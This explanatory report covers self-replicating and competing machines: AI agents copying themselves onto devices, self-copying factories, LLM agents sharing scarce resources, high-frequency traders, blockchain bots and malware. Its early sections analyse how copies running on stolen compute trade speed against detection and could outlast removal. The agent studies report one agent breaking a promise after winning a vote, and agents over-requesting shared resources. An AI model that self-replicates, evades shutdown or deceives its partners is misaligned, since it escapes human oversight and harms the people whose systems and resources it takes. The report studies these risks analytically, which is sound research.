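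An agent can save money by shutting down, an option most animals lack. Storing Qwen3.5-122B, which takes up about 119 gigabytes, costs a few dollars a month. A lineage could survive as a stored file through a long period without income, provided something restarted it later.

There have been few documented attempts to have an agent cover its own costs. Anthropic let Claude manage an automated shop in its office for about a month in 2025, and the shop lost money. Even a profit wouldn't have shown that Claude could support itself, because people stocked the shelves and Anthropic supplied the model. I know of no well-documented case of an agent paying for its own processors over a long period, let alone for those of its copies.

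A copy running on somebody else's machine has no rent to pay. The owner pays for the electricity and loses the use of the processor. On a machine that rents for $3 an hour, that loss comes to the same $26,000 a year, so the owner has good reason to find out where the capacity has gone. The owner of a television box loses almost nothing and may never look, but the box runs a model very slowly. A program that relies on stolen computing power therefore faces a tradeoff between speed and the risk of being noticed.

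### Surviving removal

Zhou and Freeman expect a population on household devices to double every few days at first, and to be hard to shut down because it has no central point. Whether it could persist depends on how long each copy lasts. Suppose the population would double every three days with no removals. Each copy then makes

ln 2 / 3 ≈ 0.23 new copies a day

In this example, a copy leaves 2.3 others on average if it lasts ten days and 0.9 if it lasts four. The population grows only if copies last longer than about 4.3 days. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, which would be too slow to stop the growth here and far too slow for copies that reproduce within an hour.

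The ten-day figure is for intrusions in general, but self-copying AI has features that make it easier to find. An unexpected transfer of a model's weights, which take up many gigabytes, is conspicuous on most networks, as is a processor that suddenly runs at full load. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine at companies that work with AI, which are also the ones with the right processors. Copies with the same weights also tend to exploit the same weaknesses, so a manufacturer that discovers one infected device can issue an update that protects every device of that type, leaving the remaining copies with no new devices to infect.

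No experiment has yet measured any of this. The researchers in these tests weren't trying to remove the copies while they spread, so survival is the least tested of the four abilities.

### Factories that build factories

A physical machine has to copy its own body, which is much harder. The best-known plan comes from a 1980 summer study described in NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). Its chapter *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposed an automated factory on the Moon that would build copies of itself, which would then build more. A journal summary, *Advanced automation for space missions*, discussed the technologies engineers would have to develop to make this feasible by the end of the twentieth century, but nobody has built such a factory.

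The main obstacle is closure, the share of its own parts that a machine can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* explains that full closure is demanding because a factory has to make all of its own components and every tool used to make them. It also needs closure in energy and information, so it has to power itself and carry all its instructions. The NASA study noted that proving closure in parts would require listing everything in the factory, down to the last screw and spring, and showing that the factory could make each item.

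Suppose a factory weighs 100 tonnes and has 99% closure. Each copy then needs one tonne of imported parts, and if people send 10 tonnes a year, the factories can make at most ten copies a year. In general,

copies per year ≤ imports per year / (mass of one factory × (1 − closure))

At 90% closure the same imports allow one copy a year, and at 99.9% they allow a hundred.

The import limit turns exponential growth into linear growth. If one factory copies itself every year, and its copies do the same, there are 16 factories after four years. In the fifth year, those 16 would need 16 tonnes of imports but get only 10. From then on they add ten factories a year, reaching 76 after ten years instead of 1,024. If each factory also wears out after 20 years and its replacement needs another imported tonne, growth stops at a carrying capacity of 200, when replacements use the whole supply. Whoever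 sends the parts can lower that capacity at any time by sending fewer.

Measuring closure by weight can make a factory seem closer to independence than it is. Computer chips might be a tiny part of the factory's mass, but making them takes some of the most complicated machinery there is. A factory that could make 99.9% of its own parts by weight, but not the chips, would still stop growing when chip deliveries ended.

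*Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) proposes reaching full closure gradually. Its plan would land as little as 12 tonnes on the Moon over about 20 years, starting with remotely controlled machines that can make only some of their own parts and using those to build better ones. The result could be anything from 156 tonnes of equipment with 60 humanoid robots to 40,000 tonnes with 100,000 robots. The model doesn't predict much, since its outcomes differ in mass by a factor of more than 250, but it does show why the last few per cent of closure matter. Once the industry needs nothing more from Earth, imports no longer limit its growth.

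In a 2000 paper, Robert Freitas, one of the editors of the NASA study, considered microscopic machines that would build copies of themselves out of living matter. He argued that they could find materials almost anywhere but that heat would still limit them. He assumed that they would use about 100 million joules to process each kilogram. If they worked slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C, they would need some 20 months to consume the biosphere. Faster machines would run hotter, so people could detect them sooner. His calculations concern hypothetical machines, but energy and waste heat would limit any physical replicator, including one with complete closure.

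### Robots with offspring

Robots can already inherit designs. In 2016 a group led by Gusz Eiben, a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, combined the digital designs of two robots and assembled a "child" from the result by hand. Eiben and colleagues in Britain later automated part of the process, using a 3D printer to make a plastic skeleton and a robot arm to attach ready-made motors, sensors and a small computer.

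This meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but the machines are far from independent. The workshop, rather than the parents, builds the offspring, and every complicated part comes from outside. People can stop the whole population by closing the workshop, which is the kind of central control over reproduction that Müller and colleagues want for AI in general.

### What limits each kind of machine now

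Copying is still the limit for agents that use private models, and how strict that limit is depends on how well a few companies guard their weights. Open-weight models don't have this limit. Those that run on powerful processors probably fail because they can't find enough suitable, poorly protected machines or earn enough to rent them. Small models on household devices still tend to fail at some step in the sequence, but Zhou and Freeman's projection suggests that this may not last much longer. For factories and robots, the limit is closure, where there has been much less progress.

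Software also depends on people to make the processors it runs on. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. If production stopped and a tenth of the remaining processors failed each year, about a third would be left after ten years. The power supply would fail much sooner without people to run and repair the grid.

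An independent machine population would therefore need robots that could run mines, chip factories and power stations, and no such robots exist. But a program that depends on people could still be hard to switch off. If its copies had spread through household devices and company servers, they would use the same electricity and networks as everyone else, and people couldn't cut these off for long without harming themselves more than the program did.

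## How do AI agents behave when they share a limited supply?

AI agents can interfere with each other long before any of them can copy or support itself. This happens when they share something they can't all use at once, such as a server or a row of car chargers. Researchers have studied such competition in laboratory games with small groups of agents. The agents in these games leave no successors, so the results show how agents compete but not how selection would change them over generations.

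### The capacity game

In the simplest game, N agents share a system that can serve C of them per round. Each agent decides on its own whether to request one unit. The system overloads if more than C agents request one, and some of the supply is wasted if fewer do.

The economist Brian Arthur described this problem in 1994 using El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that is only worth visiting when it isn't crowded. Customers can't all predict attendance correctly by reasoning alike, because if they all expect an empty bar, they all go and fill it. In 1997 Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified this into the minority game, in which players repeatedly choose between two options and those who pick the less popular one win. People can manage such games reasonably well as a group. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) cites experiments in which players decided whether to enter a market with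 limited room. The number of entrants settled near the market's capacity, although it was hard to predict who would enter.

Coin flips provide a baseline for judging AI agents. Suppose seven agents share a system with room for two. If each flips a fair coin, 29 of the 128 equally likely outcomes have two requests or fewer, so the system overloads in the other 99, or 77% of the time. If each agent instead requests a unit with probability C/N = 2/7, average demand equals capacity, and the chance of overload is

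1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ − 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 32%

A probability of 1/7 would cut this to about 7%, but average demand would then be only half of what the system can supply.

Selfish agents have a reason to request more often than this baseline. In a common scoring rule, an agent wins a point if it requests a unit and there is room, or if it holds back and the system overloads. Otherwise it loses a point. If each of the other six agents requests with probability 2/7, the seventh wins 45% of the time by requesting and 23% by holding back. In the remaining rounds, exactly two others request and the seventh loses either way. Each agent therefore does better by requesting more often, until all of them request about 34% of the time. At that point, the system overloads in about 45% of rounds.

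### Seven small models and a hidden limit

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, the physicist Neil Johnson (2026) built agents from small language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters, that a car or a hospital monitor could run without an internet connection. He used GPT-2 twice, GPT-2 Medium, and two models each from the Pythia and OPT families.

Each round, every model received a list of how many agents had requested access in recent rounds and predicted the next number. A separate program, which knew the capacity, added up the probabilities that the model gave to numbers within it. If this total is q, and d is a number between 0 and 1 that describes the agent's disposition, then

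chance of a request = d × q + (1 − d) × (1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 follows its model's forecast, and one with d = 0 does the opposite. At d = 0.5 the forecast has no effect and the agent flips a fair coin. The agents had no information about the capacity or their own number.

Johnson compared five populations. Agents in the first flipped independent coins with probability C/N. Agents in the second had identical models and learned individually, adjusting their dispositions as they played. The third had different models but no learning, and the fourth had different models and individual learning. The fifth added groups, which agents joined if they had similar dispositions and left if their loyalty fell too low. Johnson calculated the results for the first two populations mathematically. He ran the other three 20 times at each capacity from one to six, with 500 rounds per run.

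At capacities below four, agents that flipped coins overloaded the system least and identical learners overloaded it most. Learners built on different models also caused many overloads. Groups cut their overload rate by 11.9 percentage points at a capacity of two, but even with groups the system overloaded 91.5% of the time at a capacity of one. At capacities of four or more, the learners built on different models did best, with or without groups. Their overload rate fell close to zero, though groups now raised it slightly. The ranking changed when capacity was about half the number of agents, and Johnson found the same with 11 and 15 agents.

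He attributes this to group size. The seven agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Without groups, all seven might request at once, whereas a group of three makes at most three requests at once. Overload becomes rare when capacity is large enough for the opposing groups.

A simpler calculation reproduces most of the pattern, though. The dispositions started evenly spaced from 0 to 1, so the followers and the contrarians roughly cancelled out. If the models made similar forecasts, the average agent requested a unit about half the time whatever the forecast was. Average demand from the seven agents would then be about 3.5, and Johnson reports that it stayed around three or four instead of rising with capacity. The table therefore compares seven agents that each request a unit with probability one half with seven whose probability is set to match the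 capacity.

| Capacity | Overload with fair coins | Overload with probability C/7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 26% |
| 2 | 77% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 23% | 36% |
| 5 | 6% | 36% |
| 6 | 1% | 34% |

Fair coins do worse than matched coins when capacity is below half the population and better when it is above half. With fair coins, demand averages about half the population, so a smaller supply can't meet the average demand. Johnson found the same crossover, which appears here without any language models.

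This weakens his practical advice. He recommends that a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations run identical, cheap software on the cars, and that a city with five stations invest in diverse models and learning. But in his comparison, the cheap software relies on the value of C/N, which he withheld from the other agents. With five stations, the elaborate agents avoid overload partly by leaving stations empty.

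Johnson also reports that some individuals profit from collective failure. Under his scoring rule, an agent also wins by holding back while the system overloads, so a high score doesn't mean that the agent got much of the resource. With groups and a capacity of one, agents that followed their models' forecasts won 84.2% of the time, but the system overloaded 91.5% of the time, so an agent that never requested anything would have done about as well.

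### Larger models that know the limit

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) gave the game to commercial models and told them the capacity and the number of agents. Groups of three or four agents played for 30 to 100 rounds without communicating. With four agents and two units of capacity, large models (GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds. Smaller models did so in 53.8%, and agents deciding by coin flip would have done so in 31%.

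The comparison between large and small models is weak evidence that greater capability makes outcomes worse because, as Mori and Johnson warn, the runs also differed in their prompts and in how they added randomness. The 72.5% overload rate is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. With four agents and two units, an overload requires at least three requests, so at that rate the average agent must have contributed to overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet they place 19 of 20 large-model agents from four-agent games in a category whose members contributed in only 21% of rounds on average. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

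The prompts had a much clearer effect. In games with three agents and one unit, Mori and Johnson gave all three agents the same personality. Agents told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25% of rounds, about as often as coins set to C/N, while fair coins would have overloaded it in 50%. The rate was 70% for contrarians, 81% for agents that expected recent patterns to continue, and 89% for optimists.

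Mori and Johnson think these results occur because the agents reason alike and therefore make the same choice at the same time, but their measurements suggest that the agents request units too often. The diversity scores they report for the four personalities imply correlations between agents of only about 0.06 to 0.14. The optimists requested a unit about 90% of the time, and three independent agents doing so would overload the system in 97% of rounds. More randomness would help if the agents were making the same choices because they reason alike, but if they request too often, they need to make fewer requests.

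Mori and Johnson used a statistical program to sort all 154 agents from their 43 runs into three types, which they call tribes. Opportunistic agents (48%) requested a unit in 85% of rounds but rarely got one because they kept overloading the system. Aggressive agents (27%) requested one in 59% of rounds and did best. Conservative agents (25%) requested one in 20% of rounds, and their longest wait for a unit averaged 73.5 rounds. None of the three types behaved like the capacity-matched coins. The word "tribe" is misleading, since the agents couldn't communicate or identify one another and were only grouped afterwards.

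Agents that can talk may form social groups. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) describes a version of the bar game in which 20 agents communicate and move around. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed such groups, and attendance fluctuated slightly above the bar's capacity.

### Competing for processors

In the bar game an agent can ask for only one unit. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, let agents choose how much to request. The machine-learning conference ICML lists the study for 2026 as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. In one experiment, five agents share a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each requests between 2 and 8. If the total T exceeds 20, every agent receives

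its request × (20 / T)²

Suppose all five agents request 4. They each get 4, and the server runs at full capacity. If one of them raises its request to 8, the total rises to 24, and that agent gets 5.6 while the others get 2.8 each. If all five request 8, they each get 2, but if one agent then goes back to 4, it gets 1.2. Requesting the maximum is therefore always best for the individual agent, although all five would be better off if they all requested 4.

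Huang and colleagues tried three prompts, which told agents to put their own work first, to put avoiding overload first, or to pursue both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts led to less overload than the first, but none prevented it. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back, even though all received reports on the lost capacity.

In another of their experiments, three agents queue for one processor to finish identical two-stage jobs. The first stage takes six hours and the second takes four. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 each, and later hours cost $150, which the agents can't afford. An agent that finishes a stage can move one other agent to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, the first agent, A, moved the last agent, C, ahead of B. C often moved A to the front in return. A and C then used all the cheap hours, and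 B never finished.

When Huang and colleagues charged $80 for each move, the alliance broke down sooner. They count this as reduced monopolisation, but only A finished both stages under the fee. If the queue had been left undisturbed, no agent would have finished both, because the three first stages take 18 cheap hours, after which none can afford a second stage. The alliance was unfair to B, but it got the most work done, since the supply was enough for two jobs at most.

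### Trading to stay in operation

When resources are short, agents do more than compete. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) put groups of six agents, built on GPT or DeepSeek models, into simulated worlds for up to 25 days. Each agent started with 38 points of energy, used 3 a day and 0.08 for every call to its model, and stopped permanently when it ran out. It could gain more by solving cybersecurity puzzles. Each day had three puzzles, worth 14, 22 and 34 points, and only one agent could work on each. Zhang and Shang provided tools for messages, votes and transfers but no instructions on how to trade.

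In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, worth an average of 1.6 points. Of these, 34 went to agents that had too few points for the next daily charge, and 30 of those recipients were still running after it. The agents also made loans and traded votes for access to puzzles. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its vote, won the election, gave the puzzles to others, and later admitted breaking its promise.

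The puzzles offered 70 points a day, and six agents needed 18 to cover their daily charges. But across all 12 worlds, the agents solved only 62 puzzles, which earned them 944 points, and they spent nearly 1,470 points on calls to their models. The average agent lasted 11 days, while an agent that did nothing could have lasted 12.

To find out what caused the trading, Zhang and Shang changed one condition at a time. Agents in a world without puzzles made no transfers, although they were able to. Removing the instruction to survive made little difference to how often agents rescued one another. But when agents could continue regardless of their energy, transfers fell from 41 to 1 in four matched worlds, while competition for the puzzles continued. Rescues therefore depended on whether running out of energy could actually stop an agent.

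### Fishing from the same lake

Most of these supplies renew each round regardless of how much the agents took before, but in a fishery, taking too much today leaves less for tomorrow. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake, a pasture or a river. The lake holds up to 100 units, and whatever the agents leave doubles before the next round, up to that limit. The agents can therefore take 10 units each per round indefinitely. If they take 12 each, the lake refills to 80, then to 40, and they empty it in the third round. The best model tested in 2024 kept the resource from running out in fewer than 54% of runs.

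Newer models still often fail to show restraint, even when the supply is sufficient. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a version where each agent starves if it can't get 7 units a round. The lake could supply 50 units and the agents needed 35, but groups got through all 12 rounds without starvation 52.5% of the time. This average covers models of very different sizes under different rules, so comparing it with the 2024 figure is a poor way to measure progress.

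When Rehm let the agents write and vote on binding laws, the success rate rose to 75%, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Laws hardly helped when the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 units, enough for four agents. Removing one agent would have balanced supply and demand, but agents rarely passed laws to do this, though they often proposed them. When Rehm put the same law to a vote in different forms, it passed 8% of the time if the preview named the agent that would be removed, and 55% if the removal would happen only in a later round.

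Models that reason at length before answering are not consistently more or less cooperative. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) cites an experiment in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish free riders and contributed less. In Rehm's shrinking lake, longer reasoning raised the success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had removed at least one member.

### How much depends on the set-up

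These studies differ so much that none of their overload rates is a general property of AI agents. In Mori and Johnson's three-agent games, changing only the prompt moved the rate from 25% to 89%. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) describes a bar game in which agents are told in the prompt that going is "usually the better choice". The scoring also encourages them to go. An agent earns 10 points for going when there is room, loses 2 for going when it is crowded, and gets 1 for staying home, so going scores higher on average whenever the chance of finding room is above 25%.

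Agents can overload a supply even when they can see its capacity, as Mori and Johnson's agents did by requesting too much. But Johnson's crossover probably depends on the capacity being hidden, since agents that could see a larger supply might use more of it.

The effect of small numbers is harder to judge. If agents choose independently with probability C/N, the typical swing in demand is 60% of capacity with 7 agents and 2 units, but only 6% with 700 agents and 200 units. Large populations would then be much easier to serve. Correlation removes most of that advantage. Mori and Johnson show that a correlation ρ between every pair of agents multiplies the variance of demand by

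1 + (N − 1) × ρ

With ρ = 0.1, the factor is only 1.2 for three agents but about 71 for 700. At 700 agents, this brings the typical swing back up to 50% of capacity. Similarity between agents that hardly matters in a laboratory game could therefore cause serious overloads if thousands of devices ran the same model.

None of these experiments includes people who need the same supply, so they can't show whether agents would take less when a person is waiting, or whether people would give up on a service that agents keep overloading.

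### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Prompts are the easiest remedy to try, and they helped in some cases but didn't remove the incentive to take too much. The GovSim researchers tried telling agents that the resource will shrink if everyone takes more than a stated amount, a hint that *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) also describes. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves this hint out of its version of the game because the hint gives agents the reasoning that a method of coordination should produce.

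Rehm's agents proposed quotas more often than any other kind of law, and about 35% of those proposals passed. When the lake shrank, a reserve helped more. Rehm gave some groups a shared fund of 100 units, which raised their success rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, and ten of the 40 groups kept all five members. The fund could have covered the shortage of 7 units a round for 14 rounds, longer than the game lasted, so most groups failed despite having enough to survive.

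Zhang and Shang tested central allocation by letting an elected agent assign the puzzles. Compared with random assignment, this left fewer days without any allocation and shortened the longest periods an agent went without work. It also increased inequality, partly because the elected agents gave themselves more work.

Researchers have tested prices less. The fee in the processor queue applied to favours between agents, not to the processor itself. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) models a bar that adjusts its prices as customers learn when to come, which is closer to how a cloud provider could discourage use at busy times.

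A fixed rota would solve the capacity game. With seven agents and two units, each agent could take a unit in two of every seven rounds, with no overload and no waste. The agents had no way to arrange a rota in either Johnson's study or his work with Mori. Outside the laboratory, somebody would also have to update the rota as agents came and went, and block out-of-turn requests.

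## What have rival trading programs, blockchain bots and malware done?

The agents in the sharing games competed for at most a few hundred rounds, under rules that an experimenter could change. Outside the laboratory, programs have competed for decades over real money and processors. The best documented are share-trading programs, blockchain trading bots and malware (hostile software that runs on other people's computers). These populations differ in what they compete for, which variants win, who selects them and what people lose.

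### Price jumps too fast for people to stop

Programs now do most share trading. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs react to prices within a tiny fraction of a second. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, argued that on these timescales the market enters an "all-machine phase" in which people can no longer intervene. Neil Johnson, the lead author, later designed the capacity game.

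An earlier version, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), reports 18,520 sudden jumps in US share prices from 2006 to 2011, at least a dozen per trading day. A jump counted if the price moved in one direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in less than 1.5 seconds.

Jumps that lasted 100 to 200 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) were about ten times as common as those that lasted 900 to 1,000. The sizes of jumps longer than a second followed a statistical pattern known from slower price movements, but the sizes no longer fit that pattern when shorter jumps were included. The change came at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 for upward spikes. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate, so Johnson and colleagues concluded that people stop influencing prices at around this timescale.

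They explained the jumps by crowding. In their model, each program looks at the last m price movements, each up or down, and follows whichever of its strategies has worked best. There are 2^(m+1) different strategies. A very fast program has no time to analyse a long history, so m is small. If m is 3, there are 16 strategies, and 1,000 programs would average about 62 per strategy. Programs with the same strategy buy or sell at the same moment, which makes the price jump. If m is 10, there are 2,048 strategies, and few programs share one. Ten times as many programs make price swings ten times as large when strategies are crowded, but only about three times as large when they are not.

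Two later studies accept that the jumps happen but dispute the cause. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) blamed a US market rule that protects the best price at each exchange but not the offers queued behind it. A trader can therefore send a "sweep order" that takes the best offers at every exchange and then takes progressively worse ones at a single exchange, even if other exchanges have better offers further down their queues. Golub and colleagues examined 5,140 jumps from four volatile months and traced 68% to sweep orders. In one case, Goldman Sachs shares fell 1.6% in under 400 milliseconds over 58 trades, the last 57 of which were sweeps.

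Johnson and colleagues had argued that no odd rule about crashes could be responsible, because upward jumps were as common as downward ones. But that excludes only rules that treat falls and rises differently, and sweep orders work in both directions. Still, the type of order shows how a jump happened, but not why a trader sent such an order at that moment.

*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) examined 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two years and found 526 price jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. Nearly a third of the 2021 jumps came from one share, American Airlines, on one day of frantic trading. The largest price changes tended to come with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before a jump began. This suggests that jumps happen when traders cancel offers and leave wide gaps between the remaining ones, so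 that even a small order can move the price a long way. Henrichs and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter whether the traders are people or programs, but their data didn't identify the traders, so they could not test this directly.

The count of price jumps is good evidence that prices can move faster than people can react, but weak evidence that the jumps happen because many programs use the same strategies.

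Most jumps end quickly and cost outsiders little, but there are exceptions. In March 2012 the exchange company BATS began selling its own shares to the public at $15.25. Within 1.5 seconds a series of sweep orders took the price to $0.0002, and the company withdrew the shares the same day. In the larger Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost about 900 points in under five minutes and regained most of them in the next 15. US regulators concluded that a mutual fund's automated $4.1 billion sale started the fall, and that high-frequency programs made it worse by rapidly trading with one another. The data company Nanex instead blamed delays in the price feeds.

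### Why every trading firm has to keep getting faster

These programs compete mostly on speed. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Budish, Cramton and Shim studied a futures contract and a fund that both follow the S&P 500 share index. When the futures contract rises first, a program can sell it and buy the fund before the fund's price catches up. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, the median opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. The profit per opportunity stayed the same.

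Profits held steady because they depend on how far the two prices drift apart, which depends on how the market moves. Faster programs close the gap sooner but don't make it smaller when it opens. They do exclude slower programs. A program that needs 20 milliseconds to react could have profited from the typical opportunity in 2005 but not in 2011, much as a population dies out when a rival draws a resource below the level that population needs to survive (its R*).

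Suppose five equally fast firms share opportunities worth $10 million a year. A faster connection costs $1 million a year, and the fastest firms split the whole $10 million.

| Firms with the faster connection | Yearly profit of a firm that has it | Yearly profit of a firm that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | $2 million |
| One | $9 million | $0 |
| Four | $1.5 million | $0 |
| All five | $1 million | n/a |

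Each firm earns more by buying the connection, whatever the others do, so all five buy it and each ends up with half its original profit. Then a supplier offers an even faster connection for another $1 million a year. If all five buy that too, they spend the entire $10 million on speed and nobody makes a profit. A firm that refuses gets nothing from the races and may drop out, which leaves more for the rest, so the likely result is a few very fast firms.

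Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) measured these races directly in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Ordinary market data include only successful orders, so nobody can tell from them who lost. The researchers therefore obtained every message that traders sent to the London Stock Exchange about 350 large companies during nine weeks of 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel.

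The study found about 537 races a day in the shares of each of the 100 largest companies, roughly one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than a rival's, but random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. Six firms won 82% of the races.

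Both rival racers and ordinary market participants lost money to the fastest firms. When a price changes, the winner trades against an outdated offer before the person or program that posted it can cancel it. The six leading firms made about 80% of these trades but posted only 42% of the outdated offers. The other 58% came from everyone else.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005% on trading. That is 50 pence on a £10,000 purchase, but roughly $5 billion a year across the world's share markets. The trading-technology company Lime, in *So, How Do You Measure the High-Frequency Trading Arms Race?*, notes that the estimate ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race can last. Investors have still gained overall from the move to electronic markets, because trading costs less than it did when people shouted orders across a floor.

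### Removing the reward for speed

Exchanges now process orders one at a time as they arrive. Budish and colleagues proposed to end the race by having exchanges hold frequent batch auctions instead. In these auctions, the exchange collects all orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at the price where supply meets demand. If several programs detect the same opportunity, the one that offers the best price gets it.

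In a continuous market, an advantage of 10 millionths of a second can decide every race to trade on news. If the market instead held ten auctions a second, that advantage would matter only when news arrived in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, a chance of 1 in 10,000.

Most exchanges already open the trading day with an auction of this kind, according to the business school Chicago Booth. Aquilina and colleagues calculate that eliminating the races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%. This is a prediction based on data from the existing market, not the result of a trial.

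Exchanges have a reason to resist because they make money selling data and fast connections, as Budish explained in a talk for the investment firm a16z crypto. Some have instead proposed "speed bumps", which briefly delay certain orders. Regulators have ruled on several of these proposals but have not broadly agreed on what to do about the races.

### Bots that bid for a place in the queue

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep, and it grows one block at a time. Each block has limited room, measured in gas, a unit of computation. Some blockchains host exchanges where a program sets the prices, so the order of transactions within a block matters. A bot that buys just before someone else's large purchase raises the price can sell at a profit a moment later.

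*Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) documented bots that watched for ordinary users' trades and paid high fees to get ahead of them. The bots also bid against one another. If an opportunity is worth $100, a bot that offers a $10 fee can expect a rival to offer $11, and the bidding may continue until the fee is close to $100. The winning bot then keeps little, and most of the profit goes to whoever produces the block.

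Daian and colleagues warned that these fees could also undermine the process by which the blockchain's computers agree on a single record. If one block contains unusually large fees, other block producers may earn more by replacing it than by adding the next one.

Newer networks such as Base and Optimism process transactions more cheaply than Ethereum, the blockchain they are built on. They also keep pending transactions private, which stops bots from jumping ahead of people's trades. This changed which bots win, favoring those that send many transactions blindly. Each transaction checks prices on many exchanges and trades only if it finds a profit. The more often a bot tries, the more likely it is to land right after a trade it can exploit.

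Flashbots' *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025) describes a bot on Base that made 12 cents from one successful trade and paid 2 cents in fees. For each success, the bot sent about 350 transactions that found no profitable trade. Together, these transactions and the successful one used about 132 million units of gas, roughly 650 times what a simple trade of the same kind needs. Two operators accounted for more than 80% of this kind of bot traffic on Base. On Optimism's main network, such bots used about 57% of the gas but paid 9% of the fees.

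Flashbots has a stake in the outcome because it builds the kind of auction it recommends, but other measurements also show heavy use by bots. A conference paper, *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, found that bots trading in loops between exchanges used 51% of the gas on Base and 55% on Optimism in early 2025, but only about 7% on Arbitrum, a similar network. Category Labs' *Blockspace Under Pressure* puts the figure at around a quarter on both Base and Arbitrum for all of 2025. The three analyses cover different periods and count different transactions, so the share on any one network is uncertain.

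### What this does to ordinary users' fees

These networks automatically raise a base fee when blocks are fuller than a target and lower it when they are emptier. If a network adds capacity and people's demand stays the same, the fee should fall almost to zero.

Bots prevent this because a lower fee makes more blind attempts worthwhile. In the Flashbots example, the bot had 10 cents left to cover 350 failures, so it made money as long as each failure cost less than about 0.03 cents. When the fee falls below that level, operators can profit by sending more attempts, which fill the blocks and push the fee up again until further attempts are unprofitable. People then pay a fee that depends on the bots' profits as well as on their own demand.

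Between November 2024 and February 2025, the gas used on Base rose from 15 million units a second to about 26 million, while the amount used by everyone except the bots stayed at about 12 million. The bots took almost all of the new capacity, and their share of gas use rose from 20% to 54%. After February, as speculative trading cooled, other users began to get more of the growth. The bots absorb new capacity only when there are enough profitable trades to look for.

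A typical user pays about a cent per transaction, so the extra cost is small. But every computer that verifies the network has to run the bots' failed searches, which raises the cost of taking part. Higher fees also rule out services that depend on huge numbers of tiny payments. Flashbots points out that these include payments by AI agents.

*It's time to talk about L2 MEV* reports that after an upgrade made layer-2 networks such as Base cheaper to use, people who traded on Base through one popular bot paid about 43 times as much per unit of gas as other users.

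Flashbots proposes to let bots inspect pending transactions inside protected hardware and bid openly for the position right after a trade. Bots would no longer need to search blindly, and the hardware would prevent them from jumping ahead of users. A similar system has run on Ethereum for several months, but Flashbots gives no figures for its effect on fees. Auctions take time, so networks that use them produce blocks more slowly.

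A minimum fee would be simpler. If every attempt cost at least a tenth of a cent, 350 failures would cost 35 cents and the bot would lose money. Trying would then be profitable only when the chance of success was better than about 1 in 100. The fee would reduce attempts without ending them, and people would also have to pay at least the minimum.

### Malware that removes its rivals

Malware authors compete for badly protected computers. In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows. Within days another worm, Welchia, entered through the same flaw, deleted Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Its author may have meant well, but Welchia searched for new computers so intensively that it overloaded networks, including one that the US Navy used. In 2004 the Netsky worm removed two rivals, Mydoom and Bagle, and the programmers behind Netsky and Bagle exchanged insults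 in their code.

Removing rival malware became more profitable when criminals began using other people's processors to mine cryptocurrency, which means running calculations in return for coins. Two similar mining programs sharing a processor each earn about half of what one would earn alone, so a program that removes its rival roughly doubles its income. Password thieves gain less from removing rivals, since two programs can copy the same password.

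In 2019 the security company Intezer described a contest between two criminal groups, Pacha and Rocke, over poorly protected cloud servers. Pacha's program looked for known rival cryptocurrency miners, shut them down and blocked some of their connections. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks had reported earlier that year that Rocke's program also removed security software.

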